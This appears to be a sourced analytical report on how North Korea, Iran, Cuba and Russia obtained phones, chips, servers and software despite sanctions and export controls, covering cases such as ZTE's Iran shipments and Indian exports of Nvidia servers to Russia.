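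### Foreign hardware, state software

The phone's operating system is based on Android, whose basic code is open source, so North Korea did not have to smuggle or steal it. Google told Reuters that any hardware maker could use the code free of charge without violating export rules. North Korean engineers change it to remove functions and add surveillance. Their desktop system, Red Star OS, is adapted from Linux, which is also free. It adds hidden watermarks to files so that officials can trace a file from one computer to the next.

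The main control on phones is a signature check. A digital signature is a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that a device can verify without knowing the key. The North Korean government signs official apps and publications, and each phone signs the photographs and videos taken with it. When a file arrives from elsewhere, the phone deletes it unless it has one of these two signatures. The phone therefore deletes South Korean films, as well as photographs taken on a friend's phone.

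The first smartphones in North Korea had no such check. People used them to watch forbidden films, and from 2012 to 2014 the authorities pushed owners to install an update that blocked this. Later versions moved the check from individual apps into the operating system, which closed some workarounds. Officials also disabled Wi-Fi after people in Pyongyang got onto the internet through an embassy's open hotspot in 2014, then restored it in 2018 on a network that admits only approved devices.

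An app called Trace Viewer takes screenshots while the phone is in use. The owner can see when it took each one but cannot delete them or, on recent models, open them. Nobody outside the country knows how much officials use the pictures. Fortune (2025) reported that one phone, which Daily NK smuggled out in late 2024, took a screenshot every five minutes and replaced popular South Korean expressions with approved ones.

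Two escapees told Williams and Schiess that students and programmers had used Chinese software to bypass the controls on their phones, though both escapees thought this was uncommon. The state responded by blocking the connection used to do this, and a 2020 law made installing such software a crime.

Cutting phones off from their makers does North Korea little harm. Owners take their phones to one of several hundred "IT Exchange Centers" for new apps and content, since there seems to be no app store that sends out updates. An unpatched phone is also safer on a closed national network than on the internet.

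People near the border also smuggle in Chinese phones for their own use, which is a separate trade. These phones can connect to Chinese networks across the river, run none of the state's software and, unlike North Korean phones, can call abroad. The UN ban forbids both trades, but the North Korean state punishes this one while profiting from the other. There is no reliable count of the smuggled phones, and the subscription figures omit them when they use Chinese networks. Defectors told Reuters that rich North Koreans also buy iPhones abroad and use them with local SIM cards, although Williams and Schiess say that users are limited to domestic brands.

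### Graphics cards and AI research

Foreign computers are also sold openly. In 2023 Daily NK found laptops from Lenovo, Dell, HP and Asus advertised in a North Korean payment app. Some shops offered machines with Nvidia's RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card released two years earlier. One of the most expensive packages, at about $1,885, included a Dell laptop with an older Nvidia card, a phone and a clock. Daily NK could not determine how the goods had entered the country.

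Such cards can train small AI models. The RTX 3060 does about 50 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly a twentieth as many as an H100. That gives it a TPP of about 800, far below the American threshold of 4,800, so Chinese shops can sell it freely. The card is illegal in North Korea only because almost all electronics are illegal there.

University laboratories have had worse equipment than this. Daily NK reports that researchers at Kim Il Sung University, one of the country's best, had graphics cards from 2014. They ended up designing their licence-plate reader to run on ordinary processors, which suited the computers that North Korean institutions had. The army appears to use the reader already.

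In November 2025, South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a state research institute, reported that North Korea had worked since the late 1990s on compact programs for recognising faces, tracking objects and imitating speech with little power and data, according to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025). In a second report, in June 2026, INSS found that North Korea was using older Nvidia cards and Qualcomm chips in military, surveillance and hacking work, and suggested that the country could make some progress without advanced equipment, according to Ground News' summary, *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*.

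Press accounts of the first report may contain errors. Patrick, in *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, and Particle.news' *South Korean Report* both name the card as Nvidia's "GeForce RTX 2700". Nvidia does not appear to have sold a card with that number, but it did sell an RTX 2070 from 2018, so somebody may have swapped two digits. Particle.news also credits some of the work to "Pyongyang Lee University", which is probably a mistranslation of a Korean name meaning "university of science".

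A bigger limitation is that the INSS drew at least some of its conclusions from papers by North Korean universities, as the Human Rights Foundation notes. A paper that mentions a 2018 graphics card shows that one laboratory had one, but not how powerful the country's best computers are, especially if the army owns them. The headlines about "banned" chips also make the discovery sound more dramatic than it was, since gamers worldwide had been buying such cards for years.

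38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes two claims from North Korean firms' promotional material. One firm says its phone uses deep neural networks to recognise fingerprints, voices, faces and text, and another says it works with technology companies from more than 20 countries. The study also found that some North Korean AI researchers had worked with foreign scholars, including in China. A foreign co-author can pass on methods, and perhaps results from better computers, without any hardware crossing a border.

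In November 2026 North Korea showed off a chatbot called "Fountain of Wisdom", which refuses social and political questions (Morales, *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*, 2026). The chatbot is evidence of modest computing power at most, because a small language model can run on a single good graphics card. North Koreans can also start from open-weight models instead of training their own. The South Korean security firm Genians found that the hacking group Kimsuky had set up tools for running AI models on its own computers (reported in Asharq Al-Awsat, *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says*, 2026).

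### Programmers abroad

Some of the knowledge comes from North Koreans working for foreign companies. Resolution 2397 gave governments until December 22, 2019 to send home North Koreans who were earning money in their countries. In 2020 a United Nations panel of experts reported that North Korea's Munitions Industry Department was still illicitly sending IT workers abroad to earn money. Many pose as programmers of another nationality and work remotely, which makes them hard to expel.

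North Koreans working in China bring back information as well as wages. A former government programmer told Williams and Schiess that these workers filled hard drives with material from the internet for the state, which added it to a database at home. Soviet engineers had likewise found IBM's documents more useful than its stolen machines.

38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* says that some North Korean workers look for jobs in AI development, which give them training and access to their employers' technology, and that some have authority to steal it. In one case, an AI company interviewed a worker on the same day that about 20 other firms with AI roles to fill showed interest in him. This account relies on an investigator's unpublished notes and does not show that the worker got a job or stole any technology.

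### Millions of phones, but no known cluster

Without computers, North Koreans can make only limited use of what they learn abroad. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025), a South Korean study of North Korea's cyber and AI strategy, lists poor hardware, energy problems and a lack of data as obstacles. It attributes the lack of data to the country's closed network. Sanctions most directly affect hardware.

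Money is probably not the main obstacle to a small cluster. The $82 million that North Korea spent on Chinese phones in 2017 would have bought about 2,700 H100s at roughly $30,000 each. But while two dozen brands can import phones in separate consignments over several years, the chips in a training cluster have to work together in one place. A thousand RTX 3060s would have the arithmetic speed of about 50 H100s at best, and they would lose much of that speed to delays in moving data between chips.

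There is no public evidence of a large AI cluster in North Korea. This absence is weak evidence that none exists, because outsiders rely heavily on university papers, shop advertisements and defectors. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw more than 100 megawatts, which would be hard to supply or hide in a country short of electricity. A few hundred H100s would fit in an ordinary building, where satellites would probably miss them, and North Korean programmers could also rent chips in another country.

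## Iran and Cuba: phones, network equipment and copied software

The United States has restricted trade with Iran for decades, yet Iranians can buy far more foreign electronics than North Koreans can, some of them lawfully. In May 2013 the Treasury Department issued a general licence, a standing permission that sellers can use without applying, to help Iranians get around censorship. It lets sellers supply phones, laptops and communications software to Iranians, but not to their government. In 2022, during nationwide protests, the department widened the licence to cover more cloud services. An iPhone on sale in Tehran is therefore not in itself evidence that someone evaded the controls.

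### Phones and Tehran's register

Apple has no shops of its own in Iran. Traders buy phones in Dubai and ship them across the Gulf, and travellers bring others home in their luggage. By a widely quoted estimate from around 2023, Iran spent about $4.4 billion a year on imported phones, nearly a third of it on iPhones. That total is more than fifty times what North Korea officially spent on Chinese phones in 2017.

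People who smuggled phones into Iran were mostly avoiding Iranian customs duty. Iranian officials used to say that smugglers supplied most of the phones on sale, and in late 2017 the government began a national phone register. Mobile networks disconnect a phone after a grace period unless someone has registered its identification number and paid the duty.

In 2023 President Ebrahim Raisi's government stopped registering new iPhone models. Arab News' *Iran lifts its ban on imports of new iPhone models* (2024) explains that an imported iPhone 14 or 15 would stop working on Iranian networks, while the iPhone 13 and older models stayed legal. The iPhone 13 then became more expensive than the newer models, according to Iran International, which dates the ban to 2022. Buyers could evidently still find the banned phones, but many preferred to pay more for an older one that could connect. Because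 a network can check a phone whenever it connects, Tehran had a kind of control over phones inside the country that Washington has mostly lacked over chips after their first sale.

Raisi's successor, Masoud Pezeshkian, lifted the ban on October 30, 2024. The announcement did not mention the 96 percent tariff on phones costing 600 euros or more, as Iran Times' *Iranians May Now Buy New iPhones* (2024) pointed out. That tariff nearly doubles the price of an iPhone, so much of the premium Iranians pay goes to their own government. In January 2025 the government also let people register any smartphone already in the country, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran ends mobile phone registration restrictions in policy shift* (2025).

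The trade has since become harder. War with the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, and Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, the way into the Gulf (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Sanctions Iranian Buyers of Military Technology*). New import orders for phones stopped at the start of the Iranian year in late March (عسگری, 2026, *رجیستری آیفون ۱۸ به ۱۹۰ میلیون تومان رسید*). They resumed in September, mainly for phones under $400. Since October, travellers who bring in an iPhone 18 Pro have been able to register it for 180 to 190 million toman, more than $1,000 at early 2026 exchange rates.

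### ZTE and the 2018 denial order

Supplying a national network, unlike supplying a phone, takes years of deliveries. In December 2010 the Chinese equipment maker ZTE finalized two contracts, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars, to install mobile and landline networks in Iran. Both required American parts. Between 2010 and early 2016 ZTE shipped about $32 million of them without licences, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. Its managers planned to have a front company, which they called an "isolation company", buy and ship the parts. The firm they chose had no trading history, and ZTE ended up buying the parts itself and shipping them packed among its own equipment.

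Reuters exposed the trade in March 2012. ZTE paused it, then resumed in late 2013 while under grand jury investigation. The company told its own lawyers that the sales had ended, and they unknowingly passed this false claim on to the American government. ZTE assigned about 13 employees to remove records of the later sales from its databases.

ZTE agreed to plead guilty after the Commerce Department took steps that threatened its supply chain (Fortune, 2017). It paid $892 million under the March 2017 settlement. BIS suspended another $300 million and a seven-year "denial order" that would bar ZTE from receiving American exports, on condition that the company obeyed the rules and told the truth.

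ZTE had assured the government that it was disciplining 39 employees and officials over the scheme. According to the *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ZTE sent the letters of reprimand only after BIS asked about them in February 2018, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their bonuses. ZTE argued that it would never knowingly have risked a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" over such a small matter. BIS imposed the ban on April 15, and on May 9 ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased (Chan 2018, *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban*).

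ZTE evaded the rules for six years but could not last four weeks under the ban, because it bought far more from American suppliers than it shipped to Iran. Its illegal shipments to Iran averaged a little over $5 million a year. In 2017 it bought more than $2.3 billion of goods from American suppliers, according to Reuters, or over 400 times as much. The parts for Iran were easy to hide among purchases of that size, because ZTE was a large customer with an ordinary reason to buy them. The denial order stopped all of these purchases. It bound American suppliers, who had a lot to lose by ignoring it, and it covered software updates and patches as well as parts. American companies supplied 25 to 30 percent of ZTE's components, according to Firstpost's *Chinese smartphone maker ZTE pleads guilty, settles with U.S for $892 million*, and ZTE could not ship phones without them. A front company could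 not have bought billions of dollars' worth of parts a year for long without somebody asking who they were for.

President Trump then asked the Commerce Department to find a way to get ZTE back into business. In June, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, place $400 million in escrow and replace its board. BIS lifted the ban on July 13 but kept the option of reimposing it for ten years, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The ban had given Washington great leverage over ZTE, but the president was unwilling to let it destroy the company. The ban also came too late to keep the equipment out of Iran, since ZTE's last known illegal delivery there was more than two years earlier.

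Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, faced a similar case. In January 2019 American prosecutors accused it of hiding its control of Skycom, a Hong Kong company that did business in Iran. Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, admitted in 2021 that she had misled a bank about the relationship. Unlike ZTE, Huawei kept operating after losing its main chip supply.

Iran also had smaller suppliers that did not depend on a licence to stay in business. In June 2026 federal agents arrested Jamshid Ghomi, the Iranian-American head of a Tehran networking company. The U.S. Justice Department's *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge* alleges that he smuggled more than 250 tonnes of network equipment into Iran through Dubai between 2014 and 2018, and made hundreds of purchases through his own eBay account. His customers allegedly included Iran's nuclear agency and defence ministry. A court has yet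 to test these claims. If they are true, the trade ran for over a decade before the arrest, on annual sales of just over $10 million. Anyone can buy a used router, and Congress acknowledged in a 2018 law that one country's controls on widely available goods "generally are less effective" (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

### Supercomputers from imported chips

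Iranian universities have built supercomputers from foreign processors since at least 2001, when Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran assembled a 32-node cluster of Intel Pentium IIIs. The university's 2007 machine used 216 AMD Opteron cores, according to Data Center Dynamics. TechTarget's *Iran says its building an AI supercomputer despite sanctions* cites the 2007 machine as proof that trade restrictions had not kept Iran from getting what it needed. The machine was enough for teaching and modest research, but several hundred times slower than the fastest of its day.

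Amirkabir's best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in May 2021. The Telecommunication Infrastructure Company's *Iran inaugurates national “Simorgh” supercomputer* gives its speed as 500 teraflops (trillion 64-bit operations a second) at launch, rising to 1,000 teraflops, or one petaflop, two months later. The same article puts the finished machine at about 12 times the speed of the university's 2011 model. State media reported a hundredfold gain, which does not fit these figures. The table compares Iranian claims, some of them rounded or calculated from the 12-fold ratio, with the measured speeds of the world's fastest supercomputers.

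| Year | Iranian machine, teraflops | World's fastest, teraflops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 0.9 | 478 | About 550 times |
| 2011 | About 80 | 2,600 to 10,500 during the year | 30 to 130 times |
| 2021 | 500 at launch | 442,000 | Almost 900 times |

Iran's Simorgh supercomputer reached the one-petaflop scale about 13 years after an American machine passed that mark in 2008. Its components were much newer than the American machine's. The Iranian government said that Simorgh used the latest generation of graphics processors, and the state news agency admitted that some of the hardware was imported, but did not say from where. For AI work, the government claimed 30 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, equivalent to only about 30 H100 chips.

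The gap reflects Iran's smaller budget as well as sanctions. Simorgh cost about $4.5 million, according to HPCwire (2021), while Japan spent roughly a billion dollars on Fugaku, the world's fastest machine at the time. Smuggling can raise the price of each chip, but a state that wanted to match Fugaku's speed would also have needed to obtain a few hundred times as many chips as Simorgh used.

Iran has had no such trouble with bitcoin-mining machines. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2021 that mines there drew about 450 megawatts. At about three kilowatts per machine, that would mean 150,000 machines. Some came through the black market, but Chinese equipment faced looser restrictions. Mining machines perform a single kind of calculation and cannot train an AI model, but their number suggests that Iran could import and power computing hardware in bulk when foreign suppliers were willing to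 sell it.

Advanced AI chips have also reached Iran, in unknown numbers. Amirkabir University of Technology's *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)* (2025) presents the university as Iran's only public provider of Nvidia's H200, which had gone on sale about a year and a half earlier. The H200 is far above the American threshold, and the licence for personal communications does not cover it. The university does not say how many it has, and a single server holds only eight. Computing centres at other Iranian universities are small. The University of Qom's *High Performance and Cloud Computing Center* advertises two Nvidia A40s, an older and weaker model. Isfahan University of Technology's centre, the NHPCC, has a machine of just over two petaflops with Intel and AMD processors.

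By comparison, a commercial H200 machine that ranked only 15th in the world in June 2026 ran at 202 petaflops, according to TOP500's *ISEG2*. Iranian officials had promised that Simorgh's successor, Maryam, would be 100 times as powerful (Data Center Dynamics), but it does not seem to have entered service. In April 2026 an American-Israeli strike hit the data centre at Sharif University of Technology that supports Iran's national AI platform, according to The Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*.

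### Cuba's weekly package

Cuba's most successful import has been data, in the form of El Paquete Semanal ("the weekly package"), a collection of about a terabyte of films, television, music, games, apps, and software and antivirus updates. A few teams with good internet or satellite access compile a new edition each week. Distributors copy it between hard drives across the island, and customers take all of it or just the files they want.

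Prices in the mid-2010s depended on how much of the package a customer bought and on which day. The Benton Institute's *Lacking Internet, Cubans Rely On 'The Package' For Entertainment* gives $5.75 for the whole package, and LAist's *The US embargo against Cuba doesn't stop illicit TV providers* (2016) gives $2. One seller in The Christian Science Monitor's *No Internet in Cuba?* paid his distributor $15 a week and sold to about 200 clients for an average of $1 each. Some experts put the audience at six million people a week, more than half the population, but this is a loose estimate because nobody can count the copies made from other copies.

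Much of this copying breached copyright rather than the American embargo, which has exempted films, music and publications since 1988. Cubans relied on hard drives largely because ETECSA, the state telephone monopoly, offered so little internet access. The software programs and updates, which spread in the same way, are closer to controlled technology.

Unlike a smuggler of phones or chips, the seller in Havana could supply 200 customers from one copy and still keep it. Each copy is as good as the original, though the price falls during the week as the contents age. Updates arrive with the next edition of the package. An embargo could stop this only by keeping out every first copy. The same is true of model weights, since the file for a large open-weight model would fit on the same drive.

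The Cuban government has more power over the package than Washington does. It seems to have tolerated the trade for years, perhaps because the package contained no politics or pornography. According to *Farewell to the Weekly Package* (Hernandez, 2024), in August 2024 the government published a list of 125 activities forbidden to private businesses, which would end legal sales of the package. It is unclear how far officials have enforced the ban, and friends can still copy files for one another.

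Cuba's internet has deteriorated. In June, *Cuba vuelve a quedarse sin internet* (Sánchez, 2026) found that ETECSA had been dismantling Havana's public wifi zones and that crowds were gathering wherever a phone signal still reached. In July, Diario de Cuba's *Paneles solares para ETECSA* (2026) described customers and their relatives abroad paying for solar panels to keep the company's towers running. According to 14ymedio's *Los cubanos necesitan 58 horas para descargar GTA VI* (2026), the 210-gigabyte video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* would take more than 58 hours to download over an average fixed line. At that speed a terabyte would take over eleven days, so the next weekly package would be out before the download finished. These times assume an unbroken connection, but power cuts in Cuba average 20 hours a day.

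The same game is hard to distribute by hard drive. It runs only on recent consoles, and a PlayStation 5 costs $600 to $850 on Cuba's informal market. Sony's online store does not serve Cuba, and the boxed version contains a download code instead of a disc. Resellers in Cuba were asking $120 for the game in November 2026, 50% more than the official price.

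## Chips and servers in Russia after 2022

Until February 2022, Russian companies bought most Western electronics openly, with ordinary invoices and customs declarations. Researchers can therefore compare Russia's imports before and after the controls, which nobody can do for North Korea. They still disagree about how far imports fell, because exporters' records and Russian records show different declines.

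### Controls, a shared list and parallel imports

The United States announced new controls on February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. BIS extended its licence requirement to many more goods, including fairly ordinary chips and computers, and said it would refuse most applications. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia as a whole, so a Taiwanese plant using American tools now needed an American licence to supply Russia, unless its own government adopted similar controls. Taiwan, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and several other governments did so. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues calculate in *Trade sanctions* (2025) that Western countries banned the export of goods that had made up 36 percent of Russia's imports by value before the war.

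BIS restricts exports to China of chips above certain speeds and lets most cheaper ones through. It tries to keep even cheap chips out of Russia, because missiles and drones use them. Customs officers cannot check so many goods equally closely, so the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan agreed on the categories that mattered most. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) names 50 of these categories. The first tier consists of integrated circuits, such as processors, memory and amplifiers. Lower tiers include radio and navigation parts, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

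Russia responded by changing its trademark law, which had let brand owners block imports they had not authorised. In spring 2022 the government removed that right for a long list of brands whose owners had stopped selling to Russia, which legalised "parallel imports". Russian law now allows a dealer to buy Dell servers from a trader in Dubai without Dell's permission, but exporting them to Russia can still be illegal under American rules. Russian officials put parallel imports at about $70 billion by the end of 2023, but most of that was cars, clothes, household goods and other things with no military use.

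Moscow has since tightened its own import controls. In July 2026, *Russia's Online Sellers Seek New Workarounds as Moscow Tightens Import Controls* (The Moscow Times, 2026) described stricter product certification, which the government said would curb grey imports and raise revenue. Three months later, *Russia considers reinstating parallel imports of Samsung, SK Hynix products* (Chen, 2026) reported that, with data centres short of memory and storage, officials were considering allowing parallel imports of the two companies' products again. Allowing them may not help much, since memory is scarce worldwide and American controls still apply.

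### Two sets of trade figures

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022. Researchers instead use other countries' reported exports to Russia and records of individual shipments arriving there. The shipment records, which commercial data firms obtain unofficially, have become less complete since 2023.

*How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) compares exporters' reports with Russian records of first-tier chip imports. According to the exporters' reports, Russia imported roughly $80 million to $100 million of these chips a month before 2022, and a third to a half as much in 2022 and 2023. The Russian records show that imports rose. They had usually been between $50 million and $150 million a month, but reached almost $300 million in December 2022 and then settled at about $200 million.

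The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, has done the most work on the wider list. One of its studies, *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock et al., 2024), used Russian shipment records and an earlier, 45-category version of the list. Imports of the listed goods dropped sharply in mid-2022 but came to $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent below the pre-sanctions level. Almost half were products of companies from countries that had imposed the controls.

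In April 2026 the institute published a much more encouraging estimate, based on exporters' reports. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that imports had fallen to well under half their earlier level and never fully recovered, though they warned that their method would undercount. In October the institute revised its analysis after adding shipment records. KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) finds that imports in 2023 may have matched or exceeded pre-war levels before declining in 2024. Chips are the only tier in which its estimates have consistently stayed above the pre-war level.

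The revised figures are more believable, at least for chips. A Hong Kong trader has reason to hide a sale to Russia from Hong Kong customs, because Washington may sanction the trader, while the Russian importer can declare the goods openly. Hong Kong's recorded exports of listed goods to Russia have more than halved since the invasion, but the institute estimates that the real trade roughly doubled. The missing shipments are worth $5 billion to $6 billion for Hong Kong and $6 billion to $7 billion for mainland China.

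Mainland China is the largest supplier on either count. Its share of listed goods was 25 to 30 percent before the war and is now about 75 percent by exporters' reports, or 50 to 70 percent with the shipment records included. These shares measure where goods were shipped from. Chinese brands accounted for less than a tenth of the chips in Kossek and Stewart's records, even though most shipments came from China and Hong Kong. ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Hong Kong's government has said it will enforce only United Nations sanctions. The Security Council has imposed none on Russia, which has a veto.

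The other routes are much smaller. The United Arab Emirates supplied about 5 percent of Russia's listed imports in 2023. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) also name Turkey as a main route and report very large increases in technology imports by Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, though these started from almost nothing. Chip exports to Russia from such transit countries peaked at almost $10 million a month in early 2023, when Russia was importing about twenty times as much in total.

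Routes can also close quickly. India's exports of one tier of listed electronics to Russia rose from at most about $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that they could lose access to the American financial system for handling such trade. In September the exports fell to $7 million.

### Why ordinary chips get through

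The industry sells nearly a trillion chips a year, as Gerut notes, and a small percentage are AI processors. Most are inexpensive parts such as microcontrollers, the tiny computers that control washing machines, car windows and missile fins. These parts are legal to sell in nearly every country, and several distributors may handle a batch before it reaches its user.

A war uses very few chips compared with the number sold worldwide. Ukraine's government estimated that Russia was making about 115 missiles a month at the end of 2023. Even if each contained a thousand foreign chips, a generous assumption, a year's production would need about 1.4 million, or one in every 700,000 sold worldwide. Drones add to the total, but the army would still need too few chips to show up in any manufacturer's sales figures.

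Sanctions on individual sellers have not kept up with the new ones entering the trade. Kossek and Stewart describe short-lived trading firms in Hong Kong and China that sell to equally short-lived buyers in Russia, with new firms appearing soon after Washington blacklists the old ones. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found more than 300 companies that had sold Nvidia products to Russia since the invasion. According to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026), most of them appear only once in the records, and nearly 80 have been on American or European sanctions lists at some point.

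By early 2024, Ukrainian investigators had catalogued about 2,800 foreign parts from the wreckage of Russian weapons, 72 percent of them from American companies and only 4 percent from Chinese ones. The list counts types of part rather than quantities, but it suggests that Russian engineers had not found Chinese replacements for many of the chips in their weapon designs. Russia can also get fairly new products. One of its cruise missiles contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and drones, which investigators dated to March 2025.

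### Baikal, Elbrus and Russia's own factories

Russia had much more trouble replacing the processors it designed itself. Baikal Electronics and MCST designed the Baikal and Elbrus processors in Russia and paid TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to manufacture the modern ones. TSMC stopped supplying Russian customers within days of the invasion. Britain sanctioned both companies in May 2022, and this also cut Baikal off from new licences for the British processor designs it used.

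Traders in Hong Kong could not fill this gap. A front company can buy Intel processors from warehouses all over the world, but it can get new Baikal processors only if a factory agrees to make them. It could try placing the order under another name, and a customer linked to Huawei later managed to do that at TSMC. But the front company would have to give the factory the complete design, keep up the deception through months of production, and find a plant willing to take the risk for a small order.

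Russian chip factories were nearly two decades behind the leading firms. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means more circuits fit on a chip. MCST had designed its newest server processor, the Elbrus-16C, for TSMC's 16-nanometre process, with 16 cores running at 2 gigahertz. The Russian plant Mikron could go no smaller than 90 nanometres, which leading firms had reached in the mid-2000s. Mikron had made an older Elbrus, which had two cores and ran at 0.3 gigahertz.

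Even the modern versions had been hard to sell. In 2021 Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, tested servers with an earlier TSMC-made Elbrus and found them too slow, with too little memory, compared with Intel machines. So TSMC's refusal hurt Russia's plan to stop depending on foreign suppliers more than it hurt Russian computing. Customers went back to Intel and AMD processors, which they could still get through intermediaries.

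Progress since then has been slow. Baikal tried to have Russian firms package its chips (mount the finished silicon in a case with connections), but the newspaper Vedomosti reported in 2024 that about half came out defective. In 2025 engineers in Zelenograd, near Moscow, finished a Russian lithography machine for 350-nanometre chips, a mid-1990s standard. The government aims to reach 28 nanometres by 2030. The Russian outlet CNews reported that in October 2026 the European Union sanctioned some 200 Russian technology companies and their managers, including the computer maker Aquarius and subsidiaries of Element, the group that owns Mikron.

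Russia has also struggled to replace Western technology other than processors. Bank of Finland economist Heli Simola examined 22 kinds of technology product after two years of war and found that Russia had replaced Western goods in about a quarter of them, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian struggling with import substitution, study finds*.

### AI servers from Mumbai

The largest known delivery of AI chips to Russia came through Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai, India. It exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co exports Dell Technologies servers to Russia despite intl restrictions*. Two Russian trading companies imported the servers, which were worth $300 million. Specifications for 998 of them listed Nvidia H100 chips.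 The exports were legal in India, though American and European rules restrict such servers.

Each XE9680 holds eight AI chips, so the 998 servers the drug company supplied in five months would have contained about 8,000 H100s. That is about sixteen times the computing power of Russia's most powerful supercomputer before the war, which belonged to the internet company Yandex. It had 1,592 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, equal to about 500 H100s.

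The 8,000 chips were a modest number by American standards. In September 2024 Elon Musk's xAI was starting up a cluster in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, more than twelve times as many. Meta needed about 31 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model that year. The 8,000 chips could have done the same job in a little over five months if they had all been in one well-run system. But Meta had already published the model's weights, so Russia could download them for free. The chips would have been more useful for running models or for training smaller ones on Russian data, including military data.

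No public evidence shows that the servers were ever used together. Two trading companies imported them and may have resold them to many customers. Indian export records also do not prove that every machine arrived as described.

The servers cost about $270,000 each, close to what others were paying that year, which is perhaps the most troubling detail for supporters of the controls. The final buyers may have paid much more, however. The delay was also moderate, since Nvidia had begun shipping H100s in quantity about a year and a half earlier.

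Indian electronics exports to Russia surged at the same time as these server shipments, then collapsed in September 2024. The two may partly have been the same trade. If so, one warning to bankers, which came too late to stop the servers, did more to close the route than the American and European bans on the goods.

Yle's total for all Nvidia products, at least $108 million since 2022, is about a third of the value of these servers, probably because a customs form for a Dell server does not list the Nvidia chips inside separately. Customs descriptions can also mislead about processors. Recorded imports of Intel processors fell by 95 percent in 2024, yet one Russian computer maker, Rikor, said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30 percent more than in 2023.

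### Software after the vendors left

Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022, and many other software companies followed. Programs already installed kept working, but customers lost technical support and often updates. The damage builds slowly, as security holes stay open and accounting programs fall behind changes in tax rules.

Cloud software was different because it ran on the vendor's computers, so the vendor could switch it off and an unlicensed copy could not replace it. After the European Union banned the supply of business-management and design software in December 2023, Microsoft cut off Russian companies from several of its cloud products.

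Ordinary programs were easy to copy, and copying was already common. BSA, the software industry's trade association, had estimated that 62 percent of the software installed on Russian computers in 2017 was unlicensed. As with Cuba's weekly package, one copy can serve any number of users, so an export ban mainly deprives users of the maker's help.

Russia also had better domestic substitutes in software than in chips. Accounting programs from the Russian company 1C dominated the local market long before the war, and the armed forces already used Astra Linux, an operating system based on open-source code. Russian developers could expand both without relying on Taiwanese chip factories. Specialised engineering programs were harder to replace, especially the American tools for designing advanced chips. The government ordered operators of critical infrastructure to stop using foreign software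 by January 2025, but many missed the deadline.

### Higher prices and lost time

Estimates of what Russia pays to get around the controls vary widely, mainly because they compare different prices. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) calculated premiums for the priority list. Economists at the Bank of Finland tracked changes in the prices of sanctioned goods, and *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) reports these in more detail. The French research centre CEPII (2025) estimated the effect on Russian import prices.

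| Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Russia against China's other customers, listed goods, 2025 | About 300% more | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| Russia against the world price, all suppliers, listed goods | Under 50% more for most of the war | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| Chinese prices to Russia, sanctioned goods, 2021–2024 | Up 87% | Ma |
| Turkish prices to Russia, sanctioned against other goods | 25–55% higher | Ma |
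| Prices of Russian imports | Up 12% | CEPII |

The 300 percent figure means that Russia pays four times as much per item as China's other customers, but the items may not be comparable. A single customs category can include both a ten-cent chip and a thousand-dollar one. If Russia buys the expensive kind from China, including Western products shipped through China, it will seem to pay a premium even when nobody is overcharging it. In 2021, Russia was already paying China more than other customers did. The comparison with world prices is probably a better guide to what the controls cost Russia, and by that measure the premium seems to have declined recently.

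The Bank of Finland's figure avoids part of this problem because it tracks prices over time. The 87 percent rise compares with 9 percent for similar Chinese goods sent to other countries, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Ma instead describes the 9 percent as the rise in what Russia paid other suppliers. If that were right, it would have been odd for Russia to keep buying from China. Ma's description also fits poorly with *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), which found that prices often rose drastically even for goods from countries that had not imposed sanctions.

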